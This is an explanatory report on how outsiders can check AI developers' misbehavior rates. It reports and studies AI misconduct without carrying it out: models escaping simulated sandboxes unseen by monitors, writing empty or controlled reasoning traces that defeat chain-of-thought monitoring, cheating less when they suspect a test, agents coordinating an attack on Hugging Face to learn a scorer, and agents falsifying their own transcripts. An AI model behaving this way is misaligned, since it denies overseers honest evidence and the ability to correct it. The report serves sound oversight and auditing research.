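In a third test, AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网 notes, this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting them lowers it to about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

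The GPT-6 Astra card has similar findings. To measure models' control over their reasoning, OpenAI asked them ordinary questions and added an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Its trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had judged that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

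Even when OpenAI did nothing to encourage concealment, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra's traces were long. Astra's wording was also somewhat more euphemistic on impossible coding tasks, though OpenAI does not necessarily regard this as deliberate. A monitor with access to everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

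Traces still have some value as evidence despite these results. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so misbehavior that takes long planning should still leave signs. Its findings on evasion also come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give them more control over what they write. The study's two measures are imperfect proxies, but the prediction is consistent with AISI's findings.

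A judge should treat an empty trace as missing evidence, not as a sign of innocence. If 600 of the 2,000 runs in the invented claim had no reasoning, a deception rate based on reasoning would describe only the other 1,400. Developers should report how many traces were empty or very short for each model they compare.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it often shows only in the reasoning trace. Apollo found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's at the highest setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. It could therefore compare how often Astra and Sol falsified data, but not how often they showed evaluation awareness. OpenAI could make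 the second comparison in its own Codex simulation, where the rates were 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol.

Awareness of being tested could account for the whole improvement in the invented claim. Suppose the new model cheats in 6% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, the same rate as the previous model, and never cheats when it does. If it suspects a test in 1,500 of the 2,000 runs, it will cheat in 30 of the other 500, and the developer will report 1.5%.

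With the traces, an auditor could drop the runs in which the model mentioned a test. But suppose the model wrote down its suspicion in only 1,000 of those 1,500 runs. That would leave 1,000 runs with 30 cases of cheating, a rate of 3%, which is closer to the real rate but still only half of it. OpenAI's own check, which dropped every Codex task where either model showed signs of test awareness, has the same weakness.

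Awareness of being tested can also make a high rate misleading. If GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in AISI's simulations only because it recognized that the simulations were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But a trace in which the model calls the environment fake doesn't show that it would behave better in a real one, because in earlier security incidents other developers' models wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went out of scope.

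OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the results are consistent with a model that cares just as much about its score and expects the scorer to catch more kinds of cheating. Training against each hack that a developer happens to detect could produce such a model. Greenblatt still guessed that Astra was more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but thought that alignment evaluations now need independent assessment to be credible.

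Other critics focused on the honeypot test. They read OpenAI's charts as showing that Astra reasoned about grading or monitoring in about half of its runs, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They suspect that Astra often recognized the honeypot without writing that it had. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the Hugging Face incident. Chen added that the honeypot test was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning, that behavior had improved across a wider range of tests, and that the card should have explained this better. Chen also agreed that evaluation awareness is a real challenge for measuring alignment. OpenAI's launch-day summary had not mentioned evaluation awareness in connection with the alignment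 results. Six days later, the company revised the card to say that readers should weigh the absence of failures against evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

Chen's reply reasonably answers the charge of training on the test, but it does not show whether Astra behaves well when it expects nobody to notice. Traces alone may never show this, since a critic can take any mention of the grader as proof that the model knows it is being tested, and silence as proof that it is hiding that knowledge. Varying the clues that a model is being tested, as peralice did by adding a line about measurement, would be more informative. An outsider who could add and remove such clues in OpenAI's tests would learn how much Astra's low misbehavior rates depend on them.

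### The case for more than queries

Many outside evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no failures by trial and error has learned little about the untried inputs. With access to the model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, examine what its activations represent, or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

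Casper and colleagues also ask for information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which would help auditors trace a problem to its cause. They suggest protecting trade secrets through secure research environments and legal agreements.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions an exercise that supports this argument, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team limited to queries did not. The paper also cites a study in which lie detectors that used model internals were only slightly better than those that did not. Its own experiments estimate how much each kind of access helps auditors, which matters for proposals to grant them graded levels of access.

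### Three simulated audits

In each experiment, Goyal and colleagues use a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. They vary its access to the model, its data (the number of queries), and its compute (the size of the probe). At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers trained probes 64 times at each combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where more data can make up for less access, an auditor and a developer can negotiate how much of each the auditor gets.

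The first audit estimates unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, models that give yes-or-no predictions. The quantity of interest is:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The probe received between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This smaller effect makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

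In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model was about equally confident in the opposite answer. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

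With only the yes-or-no answer, probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. The first layer may help because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. A developer could try to fake the activations, but faking several layers that are consistent with each other is harder than flipping an answer.

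The third audit is the most relevant to misbehavior rates. It uses four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction directs the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and answers the same question correctly when it was not. The label therefore depends on evidence that the model could have given the right answer. The probe's input includes the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

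| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored slightly higher than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The first layer provided almost all the benefit, raising scores by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

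Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on. In the first, the model denied knowing an answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under similar pressure, it gave a different answer from the one it chose in neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established self-description. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

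More resources did not reliably raise the probes' scores on new lies, probably because the probes had partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie, which is missing from many of the new cases. Extra transcripts slightly lowered the scores when the probe used hidden layers, as did extra access for some lies. Larger probes scored about 0.03 higher.

This drop would make the detector nearly useless for checking the invented claim. Suppose 30 of 2,000 final messages are lies, and an auditor sets the detector to flag 1% of the honest ones, or about 20. If the scores for lies and for honest messages follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 22 of the 30 lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about one.

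### From small models to frontier systems

The classifiers in the first two audits are tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data. We can learn almost nothing about GPT-6 Astra from the exact gains, but the reasons for them don't depend on model size. A cheating rate is an average, much like each half of the fairness gap, so when the cheating is visible in a model's actions, an auditor would probably gain more from extra runs than from internals. However large the model, an auditor can't tell from a bare yes-or-no answer which input produced it.

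The language models are more realistic, though Goyal and colleagues say it remains an open question how their results apply to large models across a broader range of audits. Those models answered true-or-false questions and lied because a prompt told them to. The poor transfer to new lies suggests that a detector trained on instructed lies might miss different behavior, such as an agent overstating its test results after hundreds of tool calls.

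The study also leaves out reasoning traces, so it cannot show how much activations would add for an auditor who already has the raw text. The two kinds of evidence may depend on each other. To train a detector for a frontier agent's lies, an auditor needs labeled examples of that agent lying, and the agent's reasoning is the most obvious source of those labels.

### The risk of copying

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold raw traces, because competitors can train their own models on them. Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small models on the written reasoning of a larger one, and the small models outperformed larger ones with less training data. Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) trained the model Orca on explanations by GPT-4. Goyal and colleagues cite both as evidence that a competitor can copy a model's abilities with ordinary query access. Withholding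 traces therefore doesn't prevent copying, but raw traces from a frontier model would presumably be better training material than the output its customers see.

This is a good argument against publishing thousands of raw traces, but a much weaker one against showing them to auditors, who can read them on the developer's machines under a confidentiality agreement and publish only labels and counts. The relabeling procedure described earlier needs only 230 transcripts. OpenAI has already allowed something similar by letting AISI and Apollo see GPT-6 Astra's reasoning before the model's release.

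When an auditor reads reasoning traces confidentially, the public still has to rely on the auditor's word and on what the developer lets the auditor quote. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, the company could redact any non-public information from the report, which would include quotations from its agents' reasoning. Publishing a few sentences of reasoning from each disputed run would let readers judge those runs for themselves and would help competitors little.

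## The same snapshot: proving which model was tested

An auditor with the invented test's transcripts, code and sampling protocol could still rerun it on the wrong model, because the developer measured the 1.5% rate on one snapshot and outsiders usually know only the product's name.

### What a model's name leaves out

Developers save many snapshots while they train a model. Anthropic states that the figures in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and each section names the configuration it covers. Some of the figures closest to the invented claim are exceptions. The 0.06% rate of rewarded cheating comes from episodes that Anthropic sampled at every training step, so it averages over many versions that no customer will use. Anthropic found the rate roughly stable throughout training, so the final snapshot's rate is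 probably similar, but an outsider who tested the released model would have no published figure for that snapshot to compare their result with.

Outside testers may get yet another version. Anthropic gives them "different iterations of the model", which may or may not have been trained to refuse harmful requests. Apollo tested a near-final GPT-6 Astra. If a developer keeps training the model after outside testing ends, a tester could report a 3% misbehavior rate and the developer 1.5%, and both could be correct.

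The model can also change after release. The developer may edit its system prompt (the standing instructions before every conversation), change how much it reasons by default, or compress it by quantization, which stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with compressed copies. Llama 3 70B lost only 0.3 points on a general knowledge test, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. As the experiments with stricter instructions showed, an unchanged ability score does not prove that a model's cheating rate is unchanged.

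### When a safeguard passes the task to another model

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of one name covering more than one model. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous biology, cybersecurity and similar content. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who used the API got a refusal instead, unless they turned on the same fallback.

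The 93.18% that the testing company Vals AI reported for Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) was therefore a joint score for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. Neither score is Fable 5's own accuracy, which would require excluding the refused questions from the total.

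The successor's score also includes work by other models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 22.90% on SRE Bench, but other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score falls to 10.69% if those tasks count as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, though those tasks may have been easier than the others.

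The same routing would mix two models' misbehavior. Suppose the new model in the invented claim cheats in 1.5% of runs, and its safeguards pass some runs to the previous model, which cheats in 6%. The shares in this table come from tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1:

| Share of runs passed on | Where testers saw about this share | Combined cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 1.5% |
| 8% | Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | 1.9% |
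| 35% | Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | 3.1% |
| 74% | SRE Bench | 4.8% |

A developer that tested without safeguards would report 1.5%, while some customers would see two or three times as much cheating. The reported rate can also overstate how often the new model cheats. If the developer tested with safeguards on and the older model handled 400 of the 2,000 runs, the older model would account for about 24 of the 30 cases. The new model would have cheated in 6 of 1,600 runs, or 0.4%.

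In practice the two rates would not combine this simply, because classifiers stop requests that resemble hacking rather than a random set of tasks, and an agent breaking into a grader may well trigger them. A safeguard could therefore block much of the new model's cheating without making the model any more honest.

In some runs on Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in the middle of a task. If Opus 4.8 then wrote a false report about work that Fable 5 had done, a judge would have trouble deciding which model to attribute the misbehavior to. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so an auditor with only the text of the answers would not know about it.

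Fallbacks already affect published safety results. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1's defenses ran on the fallback model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but paddo notes that the safeguards cause a 5.1-point difference between their Terminal-Bench scores in Anthropic's table.

Developers also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it, and brought it back in July with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on one software benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, mostly because of debugging tasks. Its score on a benchmark of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. In August, Anthropic's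 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then the fallback model was Opus 5, so even a customer who knew about the routing might have been wrong about which model handled the fallbacks.

Anthropic also revised the system card for Fable 5 after changing its safeguards on AI development. It removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards because the footnote no longer applied. A reader with an old copy of the card would be reading about a system that no longer existed.

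Outside results can be hard to compare because they may come from different versions of a model. Gray Swan reported a 4.1% cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.2, while AISI reported sandbox escapes by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Developers should report misbehavior rates with and without safeguards, along with the number of runs each model handled.

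### Retired and restricted models

Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer replicate its results. They can still recompute the reported rate if the transcripts survive, but they can't change a prompt or fix a broken task and run the model again. Developers retire older models first, so the previous model's 6% is usually the first figure that outsiders can no longer replicate. If impossible tasks had inflated that figure, no outsider could show this by fixing the tasks and rerunning the test.

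A model can also be in service but unavailable to most researchers. Anthropic ran its main behavioral audit of about 4,100 sessions on Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted people and organizations. Most researchers who wanted to repeat that audit would have to use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards would interrupt some of the scenarios. Anthropic's comparison of behavior with different safeguards used a smaller set of about 720 scenarios in which another model simulated all the tools.

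In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because deleting the weights would make a later audit impossible. But the commitment doesn't give outsiders access to the weights, which are also only part of a snapshot. Reproducing the system as the developer tested it would also require restoring the system prompt, classifiers, fallback model and serving software.

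### Comparing outputs

An auditor who can query two endpoints can test statistically whether they give the same distribution of answers. (An endpoint is the address to which software sends requests for a model.) Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times and calculates a distance:

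distance = matches within A + matches within B − 2 × matches between A and B

For long answers, "matches" means the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If the endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should match as well as answers from the same endpoint, and the distance should be close to zero.

Suppose an auditor asks each endpoint ten times to name a color. Endpoint A, which the developer used for its test, answers "blue" eight times and "green" twice. Endpoint B, which customers use, answers "blue" three times and "green" seven times. Of the 45 pairs of answers from A, 29 match (64.4%). Of the 45 pairs from B, 24 match (53.3%). Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each, 38 match (38%). The distance is 0.644 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.38, or about 0.42.

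To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups of ten and recalculates the distance. About 7% of shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, so the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance. With 20 answers from each endpoint in the same proportions, the figure would be about 0.4%, and the auditor could conclude that the endpoints differ.

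Real tests use more prompts and longer answers. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected the mildest compression much less often. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released.

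A provider can save money by serving a cheaper model only some of the time. Honest providers also differ in their settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how a different audit responds to particular changes.

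| Study | Change to detect | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A different model | 100% for most pairs, about 75% for some Llama pairs |
| Cai and colleagues | A compressed copy gives 20% of answers | About 5%, no better than chance |
| *API-TAIL* | Another model gives 10% of answers, 200 requests | Median 99%, but 0% in one of 16 settings |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | A different model | 78% |
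| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | More or less reasoning | 61% |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | A small change in the randomness of answers | 8% |

The failure in *API-TAIL* came when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. An outsider checking a misbehavior rate would especially want to catch this kind of substitution. On 26 honest endpoints, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers calibrated two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', to tolerate the same honest variation, neither could detect a 10% substitution in short answers.

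*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to do the scoring, which defeats much of the purpose of outside verification. Gao and colleagues' method is more useful here because it can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. A tester with access during the original evaluation could save a few thousand answers to harmless prompts, and other researchers could later compare them with the public model's answers.

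A significant difference would not show that the cheating rate had changed, since a new system prompt might alter little besides the wording of answers. A match would not prove that the model was the same, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that passing does not guarantee that a reseller is providing the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognize an auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. Comparing outputs is therefore a good way to catch careless or undisclosed changes, but not deliberate deception.

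### Publishing a hash of the weights

Before testing, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, which acts as a fingerprint of the file. This takes little computing and reveals nothing useful about the weights. An auditor who later visits the developer can hash the stored file and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, nobody has altered or replaced the file since the developer published the hash.

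A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer ran the 2,000 tests on that file or uses it to serve customers. A hash of the weights alone would be identical for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, despite their different safeguards. The developer should therefore hash a complete list of components, including the system prompt, reasoning setting, classifiers, fallback model and serving software. Even a trivial edit would change the hash, so outsiders would also need a changelog to tell whether the change mattered.

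### Running the audit in hardware that records what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can also sign a statement of which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link a test result to a particular model:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
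2. The sealed environment starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement of what it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor verify the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the record in a public log.

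The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test. If the developer later serves the model from the same kind of environment, customers can verify that each answer comes from the model in the record. Using this environment for both testing and deployment closes the two gaps that a hash leaves open.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same processors without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues report the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices, the 21.7 figure compares the two unsealed setups. The sealed audit cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

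Most of that overhead came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support sealed computing to bring it down to as little as five times. Cai and colleagues measured much less on one such GPU, where sealing reduced the throughput of Llama 3 8B by 15% when it handled one request at a time and by less than 3% when it handled 64. The overhead for a frontier model could be quite different, because models as large as GPT-6 Astra need many GPUs working together, which Schnabl and colleagues described in 2025 as a limit of the technology.

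Agents make this harder because much of a run happens outside the model. For the invented claim, the sealed environment would also have to contain the coding tasks, the tools, the grader and the judge. If the judge were a commercial model on another company's servers, the signed record could show which labels came back but not which model had produced them. The record also can't show that the labels are right. If the test were badly designed, the signed result would be the same misleading 1.5%.

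Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud company. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but creates more places where the weights could leak.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, and it removes the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes that the developer publish a test result with a proof that a model with a particular hash produced it. The developer would then attach another proof to later answers so that customers could confirm they were using the same model.

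*zkLLMPoT* (2026) precisely defines a proof that ties a test result to a specific model. The auditor knows the model's architecture, the test material, the claimed number and a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. The proof shows that the committed weights yield that number, and the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computing the proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) described the technique as still far from efficient for the largest language models. Methods have improved since, but a long agent run involves many thousands of predictions, and the invented claim covers 2,000 runs.

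A proof also covers only calculations. It can show that the model wrote a particular command after reading a particular file, but not that the file came from the stated task. For agents, sealed hardware is more practical because it can run the tools as well as the model.

### What developers could offer cheaply

Developers could give outsiders much of what they need without new hardware or proofs. They could start by attaching a dated identifier to every published rate. To be useful for a system like Fable 5, the identifier has to change whenever the classifiers, system prompt or fallback model changes, even if the weights don't. Developers should also label each response with the model that wrote it, so nobody has to search separate logs.

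The developer could also keep a frozen research endpoint, which serves the tested snapshot with its original settings. Running it for one week every three months would be enough for most replications and would tie up few machines. The developer should limit access to vetted researchers, because a frozen model keeps any security holes that have since been fixed in newer versions.

Data retention terms can also keep outside researchers from testing a model. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose its private questions. Developers should let testers opt out of such storage on a research endpoint, or at least guarantee that they will not read the tests or train on them.

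Finally, the developer should state how long it will keep the snapshot available. A sensible minimum would be one year after the developer stops using the model as a baseline. Outsiders could then still test the previous model to check whether cheating had fallen from 6% to 1.5%.

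## What evaluators working inside companies have been able to check

A few outside researchers have worked inside AI companies with some of the five things needed to check a reported rate. In the fullest documented case, three researchers investigated OpenAI's agents in July and August 2026, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They read more raw material than any other outsiders are known to have had, though they did not check a published misbehavior rate. Anyone repeating the count behind the invented claim would face many of the same difficulties.

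### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI's offices investigating the behavior of a group of AI agents. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI later adapted for its honeypot test. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

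OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions at the start:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had deployed them
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behavior

None of the seven questions was about how often agents misbehave. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded several others, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

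OpenAI gave METR over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to analyze the material with OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the rate limit for this analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off cybersecurity safeguards that had interfered with it. Someone with the same transcripts but an ordinary customer account probably couldn't have done the analysis.

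The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could rerun the agents under different conditions, for example to see whether they would still have joined the attack if all their tasks had been solvable. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets.

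The transcripts also covered only agents that had used the message board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and METR could calculate that over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. It could not calculate a misbehavior rate for the whole test, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most of their transcripts were not in the data. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the board, but they would be only 3.5% of all agents if OpenAI launched 20,000.

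### How wider data changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice because they kept finding that their data was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts | Sampled messages traced to an author | What METR could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Not yet tested | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 3 of 15 about the attack | The main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
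| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 | The order of events, the large group projects, and the altered transcripts |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find out what the attackers did, but calculating proportions from those transcripts has the same problem as releasing only the 30 flagged runs in the invented claim.

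METR tested for gaps in its transcripts by sampling messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agents behind only three of them. OpenAI later found six of the 15. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR had proposed a wider dataset on August 3, but OpenAI at first preferred to keep using the existing one because assembling more would take substantial time. After this result, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search that METR could understand and assess. When METR repeated its test on 100 messages, it located 93 exactly and believed it had identified the agents that wrote six more.

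With nearly complete data, METR could see which agents had written and read each message, and so reconstruct the group projects. It found that a term it had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent, which had sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. It also learned that agents had altered some of their own transcripts. An earlier automated search for deception had not found these alterations, and a report published after the second visit would have left them out.

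METR's test for gaps is worth copying. An auditor of the invented claim could draw 100 completed jobs at random from the developer's server records and check that each has a transcript. But even if all 100 did, as many as 3% of the runs could still be missing, by the rule of three. That is about 60 runs, twice the number flagged for cheating, so the auditor would need to draw several hundred jobs to check a rate this low.

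### Why the AI analysts were unreliable

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behavior and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For lack of time, METR made little use of the results of three of those searches.

The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In both cases METR took some time to notice.

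METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as an analyst, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in a Hugging Face project, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no outright lie in either answer. But if a judge like this labeled the transcripts for a reported deception rate, it would miss cases where the agent gave a plausible explanation, and the rate would be too low.

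About 5% of the attackers were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But at a million tokens each, even the 230 transcripts in the relabeling sample described earlier would come to more than 150 million words, too much for people to read in full. Human readers would have to rely on passages picked out by an AI, so they would miss any problems it overlooked. METR partly addressed this by also reading some randomly chosen passages. Auditors could do the same on a larger scale and use a model from another company as the analyst.

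### What altered transcripts do to a count

Agents had falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggests that they hoped to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its search missed some cases that it later found by other means. It also acknowledges that skillful alterations might leave no trace.

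This 7% should not be applied to other tests, because the transcripts came from agents that had joined a group largely devoted to cheating, and many of those agents had impossible tasks. Even so, every recount assumes that the transcript is a true record of the run, and the finding undermines that assumption. If an agent successfully falsifies its transcript, the developer's judge and the outside auditor will both label the run clean, and their agreement will seem to confirm the label.

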